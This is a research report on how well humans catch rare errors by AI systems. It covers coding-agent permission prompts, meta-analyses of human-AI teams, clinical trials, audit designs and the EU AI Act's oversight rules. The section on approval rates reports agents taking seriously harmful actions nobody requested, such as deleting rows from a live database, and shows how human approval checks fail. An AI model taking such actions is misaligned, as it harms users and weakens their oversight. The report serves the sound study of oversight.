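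*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to separate the effect of an AI label from the quality of the code. Participants reviewed human-written code with planted faults, and some saw a comment attributing parts of it to an invented AI tool. The paper's title indicates that reviewers were no less careful with the labelled code and took longer over it. This fits the extra review time for AI-labelled work at the company whose output doubled. But reviewers can't learn from a label how accurate the AI is, and people who have seen an AI make hardly any mistakes might react differently.

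### What a 97% approval rate means

Coding agents create a second checking task because they take actions as well as write code. Many agents ask the user for permission before they delete a file, install a program or send data to another computer. The user sees a short prompt and approves or rejects the action, often in the middle of other work.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *The human in the loop illusion*, published in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, attributes an earlier figure of 93% to Anthropic. Anthropic suggests that many users approve them reflexively, which is the "approval fatigue" that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

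The approval rate alone can't show whether users catch harmful commands. If 1% of prompts are for harmful commands, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts, more than real users do. A user who approves 97% could be catching every harmful command and rejecting about 2% of the harmless ones, or catching no harmful commands and rejecting about 3% of the harmless ones at random. The approval rate usefully limits how many harmful commands a user could be catching only when such commands are common. If they made up 10% of prompts, a user who rejects 3% of prompts could catch at most 30% of the harmful commands.

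Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans often involve choices that a user may have a preference about, while most commands are routine, so reading plans more critically than commands could be a sensible use of limited attention.

An experiment that Anthropic describes in the same post provides stronger evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier prompts.

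This is one of the closest tests of how well people check AI when its errors are very rare. For a tester who had seen 50 harmless prompts before the planted one, errors made up less than 2% of prompts. The sample is large enough to estimate the overall hit rate to within about two percentage points. Reasonable caution about false alarms seems unlikely to explain the result. Even an ideal reviewer can miss most errors this rare if misses and false alarms are equally bad, but these commands were clearly dangerous, and wrongly approving one on a real computer could be far worse than wrongly rejecting a safe one.

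The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, and may have assumed that nothing they did there could cause real damage, which would be another good reason to approve. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the evaluation concerned permission prompts. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check.

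The drop from 17% to 5% has several possible explanations. Testers may have grown tired, learned that the prompts were always harmless, or fallen into the habit of pressing the same key. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been faster and less careful from the start. The post doesn't report how often testers rejected harmless commands, so readers can't tell whether testers got worse at distinguishing harmful commands from harmless ones (lower sensitivity) or became less willing to reject any command (a higher criterion).

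People also approve harmful actions outside experiments. Anthropic used an AI model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure was 2.4% in flagged sessions with the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in their users or tasks. Flagged sessions are also unusual, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary use.

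### From approving to interrupting

Many users eventually stop approving each action. As of June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. A rule that covers only safe commands can help the reviewer, because harmful commands then make up a larger share of the remaining prompts. But most of the users who had written rules made them broad enough to allow almost anything, which also removes prompts for harmful commands.

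Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work the agent does before it stops.

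Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for problems to correct. That is plausible, but the interruption rate would rise even if users became no more vigilant, because someone who approves each action rarely needs to interrupt. Also, not every interruption means that the user caught an error. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but in 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who complete 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start, since those who disliked the tool would have stopped using it.

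Interrupting also works only if the user notices the problem in time. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. Someone supervising a turn that long is, much like Bainbridge's plant operator, watching a process that usually needs no help. The user can often undo a mistake, since only 0.8% of the actions that Anthropic sampled from its wider business appeared irreversible. A person has to catch errors in irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, before the agent acts.

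## Comparisons of AI alone with AI plus a human reviewer

An organisation can test directly whether its reviewers are worth keeping by comparing the AI's results before and after review. Hit rates alone are not enough, because reviewers also make some correct outputs wrong.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison tests the AI alone, the person alone and the pair on the same cases. Suppose a doctor gets 75% of diagnoses right alone, an AI gets 90% right alone, and the doctor gets 85% right with the AI's help. The pair does 10 percentage points better than the doctor alone but 5 points worse than the AI alone. A study that tested only the doctor, with and without AI, would show the improvement but not the loss. Researchers call it "augmentation" when the pair does better than the person alone, and "synergy" when the pair does better than both the person and the AI.

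Scoring the AI on its own is usually easy. An organisation can save each output before anyone edits it, then have experts grade the original and edited versions without knowing which is which.

The comparison also has to weight errors by how much harm they do. In the invented figures below, a human reviews 10,000 outputs, and a severe error does 100 times as much harm as a minor one.

| | Minor errors | Severe errors | All errors | Harm, in minor errors |
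|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI alone** | 90 | 10 | 100 | 1,090 |
| **AI plus reviewer** | 126 | 4 | 130 | 526 |

Review lowers accuracy from 99% to 98.7% but cuts the harm by half.

Comparing near-perfect AI alone with the same AI plus a human reviewer takes many cases, because the results can differ only where the reviewer changes an output. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the errors of a 99% accurate AI and spoils 0.2% of its correct outputs. In 10,000 outputs, she would fix about 50 and spoil about 20. In 300 outputs, she would on average fix 1.5 and spoil 0.6, too few to tell whether she helps.

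### The 2024 meta-analysis and its successors

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, is the best-known summary of such comparisons. It covers 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the pair did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than the person alone, but 0.23 worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

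When the person was more accurate than the AI, the two together beat the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was more accurate, they fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. The second result is more relevant to near-perfect AI, because a human reviewer could rarely match it alone.

In one set of experiments in the analysis, participants from the same pool did two tasks in which the AI was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. They would have scored the same by accepting the AI's answer in a random 78% of cases and using their own in the rest. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must often have known when to trust it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging which of its answers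 to accept.

These experiments don't establish whether adding a human reviewer improves on AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is different from checking finished work for errors. For example, a reviewer can check the citations in a legal brief without being able to write the brief. The analysis also groups experiments by whether the person or the AI performed better, not by how accurate the AI was. Some studies estimated accuracy from as few as 15 images, and a 99% accurate AI would usually get all 15 right.

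Later work has weakened some conclusions of the 2024 meta-analysis and reinforced others. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found neither an overall gain nor an overall loss among the studies from 2022 and 2023. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined its 74 papers and found that participants typically had one session of about 30 trials, without practice or feedback. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. With this feedback, a person and AI together did 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, and without it they did 0.17 worse, but neither figure is clearly different from zero.

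The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answers. Pairs did worse than the better of the two by 0.31 with explanations alone, but tended to do better, by 0.30, with explanations and feedback. Only 24 results come from studies that combined explanations with feedback, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them may explain the contrast. Feedback could also work differently with near-perfect AI, because reviewers would mostly learn that the AI is right. That should reduce needless overrides but, as the searches for rare targets suggest, could also make reviewers miss more errors.

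The same team has since repeated its analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and found nearly the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the results.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| **Kind of AI** | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| **Pair compared with the person alone** | +0.64 | +0.53 |
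| **Pair compared with the better of the two** | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| **Experiments that measured the AI alone** | 106 | 54 |

The 2026 analysis compares human-AI pairs with people alone in 451 experiments, so only about one in eight experiments could show whether people improved on the AI. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage of the automated process and describe this as a sanity check rather than a formal test of the process's reliability. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the newest models.

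Pairs of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. Dividing the work prevents a less accurate person from making every final decision, but it also means that nobody checks the AI's parts.

### Radiologists and physicians

Medical experiments help explain why people fail to improve on an AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists AI predictions, contextual information the AI lacked, or both. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's evidence and their own as independent, although both came partly from the same image.

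The second mistake makes radiologists too sure of themselves when the AI agrees with them. Suppose disease and health are equally likely beforehand, and a shadow on an X-ray makes disease four times as likely as health. A radiologist who sees the shadow should be 80% sure of disease. If the AI reports disease because of the same shadow, she should still be 80% sure. But if she counts its report as separate evidence, she will be 94% sure (odds of 16 to 1). Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, hospitals should give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

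In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh, Robert Gallo and colleagues, access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' scores when they diagnosed written cases. The median score was 74% for physicians without the model and 92% for the model alone.

Some of the same researchers then tested whether a better way for clinicians and AI to work together would help. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases and scoring with 70 clinicians and a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with the clinician's and criticised both. Clinicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered first and then revised after seeing the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw the analysis first. The AI alone averaged 87%.

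The difference between the AI alone and the clinicians who used it was not statistically significant. The trial therefore doesn't show that the clinicians made the AI's diagnoses worse, but it also provides no evidence that they improved them. Clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases after seeing it, and made them worse in 12.

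The order also affected how independent the AI's opinion was. In a sample of cases, the AI listed all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, but 3% of the time when the AI did. Everett and colleagues interpret this as the AI anchoring on what the clinician had typed. An organisation that wants two independent opinions should therefore hide the person's answer from the AI, as well as the AI's answer from the person.

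Broader reviews of clinical studies reach similar conclusions. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* analysed 52 studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, especially that of less experienced clinicians, but that the two rarely achieve full complementarity. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of work with language models, found that clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone. Documentation quality improved, but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%. None of these studies provides evidence about near-perfect AI. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and even the 92% score in the first trial measures reasoning on difficult written cases, not the rate of correct decisions in ordinary practice.

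### How an average can hide rare, severe failures

An AI and a human reviewer can do excellently on average and still fail badly in the few cases where the AI is wrong. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) is a commentary by researchers on their own study of 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Some saw an AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention.

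The researchers measured how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases. Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Doing 100% worse means participants were no more worried about emergencies than about other patients, and doing more than 100% worse means they were more worried about the other patients. Marking the relevant data on the patient's chart alongside the prediction made no significant difference.

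If the AI misled nurses this badly in one case in 100 and helped them in the other 99, their average performance would still be about 58% better than without it. A hospital that looked only at the average would consider the AI a great success. AI Frontiers therefore recommends testing how people perform with an AI separately on cases where the AI does well, struggles and fails.

The experiment shows how the AI affected the nurses' performance, but not whether the nurses improved on the AI alone. In the misleading cases, the AI alone would also have been wrong, so the nurses who saw its predictions may have done no worse than it would have. But unaided nurses had handled some of those cases easily. The nurses therefore had knowledge that could have corrected the AI, but did not use it once they saw the prediction.

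### The case for withdrawing review

One view is that people should stop reviewing an AI's output wherever their overrides do more harm than good. Even professionals can fall far short of the break-even condition, as did the recruiters who overrode a flawless AI 15% of the time.

In a model by Amin and colleagues, this becomes more likely as AI improves. A person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity from a common pool of clues, and the person combines the two estimates as if they had no clues in common. Suppose the person knows a quarter of the AI's clues, and nobody has prior expectations about the answer. The combined estimate beats the AI's only if the AI has fewer than about 2.7 times as many clues as the person. Beyond that point, the person gives too much weight to the evidence shared with the AI. If AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the AI's estimate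 eventually becomes better than the combined one.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI was confident. But they also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. The best policy let the AI decide alone when it was confident and gave people the uncertain cases, along with the AI's prediction.

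The reviewer in the earlier example, who catches 70% of errors and objects to 5% of correct outputs, can reduce the number of errors if she checks only the outputs the AI is uncertain about. Suppose the AI makes 18 errors in 9,000 confident outputs and 82 in 1,000 uncertain ones, and every false alarm turns a correct output into an error. Checking only the uncertain outputs removes 57 errors and adds 46, so the total falls from 100 to 89. Checking all 10,000 would raise it to 525. But nobody looks at the 18 confident errors, and the policy may be a bad one if those include wrong drug doses.

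There is therefore good evidence for withdrawing human review where an organisation has measured its own reviewers' performance and weighted errors by their severity, but weak evidence for doing so as a general rule with near-perfect AI. In the meta-analyses, a needless override and a missed disaster mostly count equally, and a second look at disputed outputs would prevent many needless overrides. An organisation that withdraws review also needs another way to learn how often the AI is wrong, such as regular audits.

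### The case for keeping review

Those who oppose removing human reviewers give three reasons: rare errors may do serious harm, the AI may encounter unfamiliar cases, and people can be held accountable for decisions and can hear appeals.

If an AI is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and a missed error does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, any reviewer who objects to wrong outputs more often than to correct ones does more good than harm, leaving aside the reviewer's time. But making an error more harmful doesn't make reviewers more likely to catch it. The testers who worked with Anthropic's coding agent approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. Reviewers who catch so few errors are a poor main safeguard against a disaster, even if they are worth having. In the German screening study, by contrast, reading the exams that the AI had rated normal found 20 cancers, but it also led to many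 unnecessary recalls.

According to *Confirmation bias*, Liu and colleagues found in 2021 that people working with an AI did not beat the AI alone in three difficult tasks when the examples were unlike its training data. It is plausible that people would help with unfamiliar cases, because they can reason about situations that an AI has never seen, but this result shows that such cases don't automatically give them an advantage. The result concerns older AI and only a few tasks.

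The case for including a human reviewer is stronger when the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did better when they had contextual information the AI lacked. In the model by Amin and colleagues, the AI can't obtain some clues, such as certain observations at the bedside, however capable it becomes. A nurse who can see that a patient looks grey has a reason to overrule a reassuring score. A clerk who sees only the form the AI sees has much less to contribute, unless they can make further enquiries. The reviewer's advantage can shrink if developers give the AI new sources of information.

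Accountability is a separate reason to keep a human reviewer, since a person may owe an explanation for a decision even if the AI makes fewer mistakes. But a reviewer's signature doesn't guarantee accountability. An official who signs 500 decisions a day may only take the blame for errors she had no realistic chance of finding. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that officials under time pressure can remain formally responsible while merely approving what a system recommends. He also reports that people who came to rely on direct answers from an AI became worse at detecting even obvious errors. His article is an opinion piece about government, but users who click through an agent's permission prompts are similarly responsible for actions they haven't really checked.

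Someone can also be responsible for a system without reading every output. A hospital is responsible for its laboratory machines even though no doctor repeats each blood test. Appeals make better use of a person's time because the people affected select the cases. If an AI gets 1% of 10,000 decisions wrong, and half of the people affected by those errors appeal along with 2% of everyone else, about 20% of the 248 appeals are justified, so errors are about 20 times as common among the appeals as among all decisions.

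Appeals work only for errors that someone can notice and has a reason to contest. A rejected benefits claimant may appeal, but a woman whose cancer the AI missed doesn't know anything is wrong, and someone who was overpaid has no reason to complain. None of the experiments described here tested how well people correct an AI's decisions on appeal. The need for accountability therefore supports having a person with the time and authority to investigate, but it doesn't by itself justify a quick review of every output.

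### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

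Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able, as far as is appropriate, to understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an AI's output. AI Frontiers criticises the Article for not examining how AI shapes human decisions. This is slightly unfair, since the Article mentions automation bias, but people can be aware of a bias without overcoming it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

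For most systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in video footage to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for some police, migration and border uses. Even this rule doesn't set a minimum accuracy for their checks.

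Article 14 does not explicitly require proof that overseers catch errors. It sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch, and it does not require anyone to test them with known errors or to compare the AI alone with the AI plus a person. Other parts of the Act require developers to test high-risk systems and to judge the remaining risks acceptable, so a developer who relies on human review to reduce a risk may need some evidence that it does. Article 14's word "effectively" could also be read more strictly. For instance, to meet the European Data Protection Supervisor's definition of effective oversight, an organisation would have to show that its reviewers improve outcomes, which would be difficult without comparing results with and without them.

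## Tests of designs meant to keep rare errors detectable

The AI Act requires effective oversight but leaves organisations to work out how to achieve it. An organisation that keeps its reviewers can change which outputs they see, what they expect to find, how they check, or who does the checking. Showing reviewers more errors makes errors less rare among the outputs they check. Rarity and the AI's good record can lead reviewers to miss more errors, and changing their expectations may prevent this. Changing how they check or who checks may help with errors that are hard to see.

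### Showing reviewers more errors

The most direct remedy is enrichment, which means choosing outputs for review that are more likely to contain errors, such as those in which the AI is least confident. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 100,000 outputs, an error rate of 0.1%, and 60 of those errors are in the least confident 2% of outputs. People who review only those 2,000 outputs would then face an error rate of 3%.

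| | Outputs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Least confident 2%, reviewed** | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |
| **All others, not reviewed** | 98,000 | 40 | 0.04% |

Reviewers now meet an error about once in 33 outputs instead of once in 1,000. According to signal detection theory, this could help a lot. An ideal reviewer with d′ = 2 who considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm would catch 44 of the 100 errors if she read every output. If she read only the 2,000 uncertain outputs, she would catch about 56, while reading a fiftieth as much and raising fewer than half as many false alarms.

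The calculation assumes that the uncertain outputs are no harder to judge than the rest. If they are harder and her d′ is only 1, she will have to object to almost three quarters of the correct outputs to catch about the same number of errors. People also don't always take advantage of an enriched queue, as the experiment with 122 low-confidence questions showed.

The other 40 errors go unnoticed because nobody reviews them. In these cases the AI is confidently wrong, for example because it applies last year's income limit to every benefits claim. An update can make this problem worse while the AI seems to improve. Suppose the new version still makes 100 errors, but only 20 of them fall in the least confident 2% of outputs. Reviewers will then find errors in 1% of the outputs they see instead of 3%, while the number of unreviewed errors doubles to 80.

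To discover this, an organisation also has to audit a random sample of the confident outputs, using a more thorough method than ordinary review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes such an audit in SNAP, the American programme that helps low-income households buy food. Every month, states draw a random sample of households. Auditors re-examine each file, interview the household again and collect new information about its circumstances.

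Auditing a near-perfect AI measures its error rate but removes very few errors. A random sample of 2,000 from the 98,000 unreviewed outputs would contain 0.8 errors on average, and 44% of such samples would contain none. If the hidden error rate rose tenfold, the same audit would find about eight errors, enough to reveal a serious breakdown. Detecting a doubling, like the one after the update, would require a sample of about 22,000 outputs. The audit also needs its own queue, because mixing 2,000 audit cases with the 2,000 uncertain ones would halve the error rate that reviewers see.

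An organisation can also choose which cases to check by something other than the AI's confidence. Chohlas-Wood simulated an extra check of SNAP cases before payment. In one version, reviewers started with the households a statistical model rated most likely to have a payment error. In another, an AI read each file and flagged specific discrepancies, such as wages that did not match a pay stub. Using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with AI flags.

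That result depends on assumed figures. In the simulation, the AI flags 80% of the errors that are visible in a file, and 80% of its flags are right. A reviewer takes 5 minutes to check a flag and corrects 80% of the real errors it identifies, while searching one part of a file without a flag takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time. Flags alone would correct 64% of visible errors. But SNAP errors are common, and new federal rules penalise states whose errors reach 6% of the money they pay out. If only 0.1% of cases contained an error, an AI that flagged 80% of errors would have to wrongly flag no more than about one correct case in 5,000 for 80% of its flags to be right.

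The two methods also miss different errors. An AI can't flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned, because the file contains no trace of it. A risk score may still send that household to a reviewer, but the reviewer then has to find the missing income.

### Changing what reviewers expect

In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues tried to keep searchers alert with short bursts of frequent targets. Volunteers searched 1,000 simulated X-rays of luggage, 2% of which contained a weapon. Ten times during the search, the researchers inserted 40 extra bags, half of them with a weapon, and gave feedback on those bags only. According to Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the volunteers' miss rate was then no higher for the rare weapons than for the frequent ones.

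They also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same, so the bursts mainly made them more willing to report a weapon. In two later studies, one of baggage screeners and one of specialists who look for cervical cancer, bursts also improved sensitivity. The method added 400 bags to 1,000 real ones, which is a lot of extra checking, and the effect of each burst wears off within a few dozen cases.

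Planted errors can spread the same reminder through the working day, and airports in many countries already project fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, mainly to train and monitor screeners. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters, with extra displays containing known targets scattered among the real ones. In one experiment, this raised the share of real targets they found from 69% to 74%, with hardly any false alarms. But students improved most on the letter planted most often, and in another experiment they did not improve at all on a letter that was never planted. Chen and Howe compared planting with double screening, which takes about the same amount of work. In their simulated breast screening, either two people read each image, or one person read it along with enough planted tumours to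 raise prevalence from 4% to 44%. With blurred, realistic tumours, planting probably increased the hit rate, but it nearly tripled false alarms, to about 20%, and did not change how well people could tell images with tumours from those without. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. The two results are compatible, because a blurred tumour is harder to recognise than a letter even when someone looks straight at it. An organisation that plants errors in AI output also has to guess which kinds of error the AI still makes, and its reviewers may get no better at finding the kinds it didn't think of.

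Feedback about their own performance also affects how well people detect rare targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) reports five experiments with targets that appeared 4% of the time. Untrained volunteers searched either for a letter or for tumours that the researchers had pasted into mammograms. The table compares each group with one that did the same search without the intervention.

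| Intervention | Search | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report of missing about 40% of cancers when most people miss 20% | Mammograms | Fewer | More |
| False report of missing slightly fewer cancers than most people | Mammograms | No clear change | No clear change |
| False report of too many misses and too many false alarms | Mammograms | No clear change | More |
| Signed pledge to search as well as possible | Letters | Fewer | No clear change |
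| Signed pledge to search as well as possible | Mammograms | No clear change | No clear change |
| Passage about the medical importance of the search | Mammograms | Fewer | No clear change |

Volunteers who were criticised for their misses became more willing to report a cancer but no better at recognising one. When they were told that they were also raising too many false alarms, they raised even more. The passage about medical importance had the best result in the mammogram search, but it also worked by making people more willing to report a cancer. Each group had only 20 people, so a modest rise in false alarms could easily have gone undetected. Professionals may respond differently because they already know that a missed cancer matters.

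Lying to reviewers would stop working once they found out. But if audits show that reviewers really do miss 40% of errors, an employer may get a similar effect by telling them so.

Rewards can make people more attentive to rare targets. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023), people searched for three kinds of target under time pressure and earned points toward a lottery. When the rarer kinds earned more points, people found them faster and missed fewer of them than when all kinds earned the same. Rarity still had a stronger effect than reward at the levels tested. An employer could similarly pay more for catching a wrong drug dose than for catching a misplaced comma, but it would need to know the right answers to pay correctly.

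### A field experiment on feedback and pooled judgements

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping and colleagues used DiagnosUs, a commercial platform where people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images, to test feedback. The 290 participants judged whether images of white blood cells showed blast cells, which the instructions in an earlier laboratory study described as cancerous.

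Two thirds of the images represented the platform's real work. Of these, 20% always showed blast cells, and participants got no feedback on their answers. The remaining third had known answers, which participants saw after each response. Blast cells appeared in 20% of these feedback images for some participants and in 50% for others.

Participants who got the balanced feedback missed fewer blast cells in the real work but raised more false alarms. When 20% of the feedback images showed blast cells, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blast cells and wrongly reported 10% to 15% of the other cells as blast cells. When 50% did, the two error rates were much closer together. The change is easy to make on a platform like this, which already mixes in images with known answers to score its workers. Whether it is an improvement depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

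The platform also combines several people's answers for each image, which cancels mistakes that vary from person to person but not a bias that everyone shares. Suppose the typical participant is 35% sure that a faint blast cell is a blast. Some will say 25% and others 45%, but the average of nine answers will still be close to 35%, and the platform will label the cell normal. Asking 90 people would only bring the average closer to 35%.

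Epping and colleagues therefore corrected the average itself. Half of the participants had given probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and the images with known answers showed how far the pooled probabilities were from the truth. The correction uses the formula

ln[f/(1 − f)] = α ln[p/(1 − p)] + β,

where p is the pooled probability and f is the corrected one. The number β shifts all the answers up or down, and α makes them more or less extreme. With α = 1 and β = 1.5, for example, a pooled probability of 35% becomes 71%, and the platform labels the cell as a blast.

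The researchers first applied the formula to each person's answers separately, which made the problem worse. In the group with 20% feedback, pooled answers then missed about 55% of blast cells. In one set of these labels, about three quarters of the images with a pooled probability between 29% and 43% showed blast cells. Applying the formula again to the pooled probabilities reduced the miss rate to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Pooled yes-or-no answers from the same kind of feedback missed 28%.

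This is a large improvement, but the participants labelled images rather than checking an AI's work. Blast cells were also 200 times as common as errors from an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. An organisation copying the method would need several reviewers for each output and enough known errors to estimate α and β. Near-perfect AI makes very few errors, so most of the known errors would have to be found through large audits or planted deliberately.

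### Changing the reviewer's task

An organisation can ask reviewers to judge each case before they see the AI's answer, so that the answer can't influence their first opinion. Suppose a reviewer is right in 90% of yes-or-no decisions, the AI is right in 99%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 10,000 cases, the AI makes 100 errors. The reviewer and the AI disagree 1,080 times, and 90 of those disagreements, or one in twelve, are AI errors. But the reviewer has to decide all 10,000 cases herself, so the AI saves her no work, and she still has to recognise which 90 of the disagreements she got right.

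The studies described earlier don't show a clear benefit from judging first. Clinicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues scored no higher when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and the people who rated educational videos judged first but still missed more than half of the planted errors. Neither study involved rare errors, so they don't rule out a benefit when people have come to trust a very reliable AI.

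Just slowing people down has not worked well. Becker and colleagues list several attempts to make searches more thorough, such as imposing a delay before people could answer, showing each half of the display separately, and using an eye tracker to show people which areas they had not yet looked at. None of these methods eliminated the low-prevalence effect, so software that makes a reviewer wait ten seconds or scroll to the bottom of a page before approving it may achieve little.

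Changing the question people are asked has worked better in the laboratory. Taylor and colleagues asked people to choose the item that most resembled the target, instead of deciding whether a target was present. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, and when there was a target, people often chose it. In a real search, though, someone who always chooses an item raises a false alarm whenever no target is present. Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore added a second step in which people decided whether the chosen item was a target, and the low-prevalence effect returned.

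A reviewer could similarly pick out the claim in each AI-written report that is most likely to be wrong. The experiments suggest that she should not judge that claim by her own impression. If she looks it up instead, she has to do one look-up per report, and she will still miss any error in the other claims. None of the studies described here tested this version on AI output.

Software can also show reviewers where to look. In the translation experiment by Sarti and colleagues, highlighting suspect words helped professionals correct more of the planted errors, even though many highlights marked text that needed no change. If the AI were more accurate, an even smaller share of the highlights would mark real errors, unless the highlighting also became more selective. Highlights also can't mark a sentence that the AI left out.

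Another option is to give reviewers a reliable tool they can check with whenever they want. Bowden, Long and Loft tested one in simulated air traffic control, where automation detected conflicts between aircraft but failed once. Participants with the tool responded to the failure faster than those who had only the automation. They were still slower than people who had the tool and detected conflicts by hand, although both groups began using the tool at about the same time. The researchers suggest participants had to decide whether to believe the tool or the automation, which had been right until then. A reviewer who looks up a figure and finds a different one may likewise assume at first that she has misread the source.

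Reviewers can make better use of their time if an AI's weaknesses are predictable. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors on 10,000 pages, and 80 of them are on the 500 pages that contain tables. People who review only those pages will find an error on 16% of them. They will also see the tables that the AI got wrong with high confidence, which selecting pages by low confidence would miss. But they won't see the other 20 errors, and an update to the AI may change where it is weak.

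The evidence for this design is indirect. The Wharton summary proposes it on theoretical grounds. The study of rail signallers fits the idea that people learn where checking is unnecessary, but it did not measure how many failures the signallers caught.

### Using AI to find errors

An AI checker can be affected by how rare errors are, as the one in *Counting the Bandages* was, even though it doesn't get tired. It may also make the same mistakes as the AI it checks. But AI checkers have become very good at finding some kinds of planted error.

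In a 2008 study, 607 peer reviewers assessed reports of clinical trials that contained deliberate flaws, such as faulty randomisation. On average, they found 27% of the flaws. A team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California later gave the same reports to 15 language models. The Polish technology site GeekWeek reports that, in the team's 2026 preprint, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the flaws and the weakest found more than half.

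The comparison is unfair to the human reviewers. Nobody had asked them to list every flaw, so many may have stopped once they had found one serious enough to reject the paper. The models could also use newer standards for clinical trials. Memorised text probably does not explain the models' success, because they did as well or better on altered versions of 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended.

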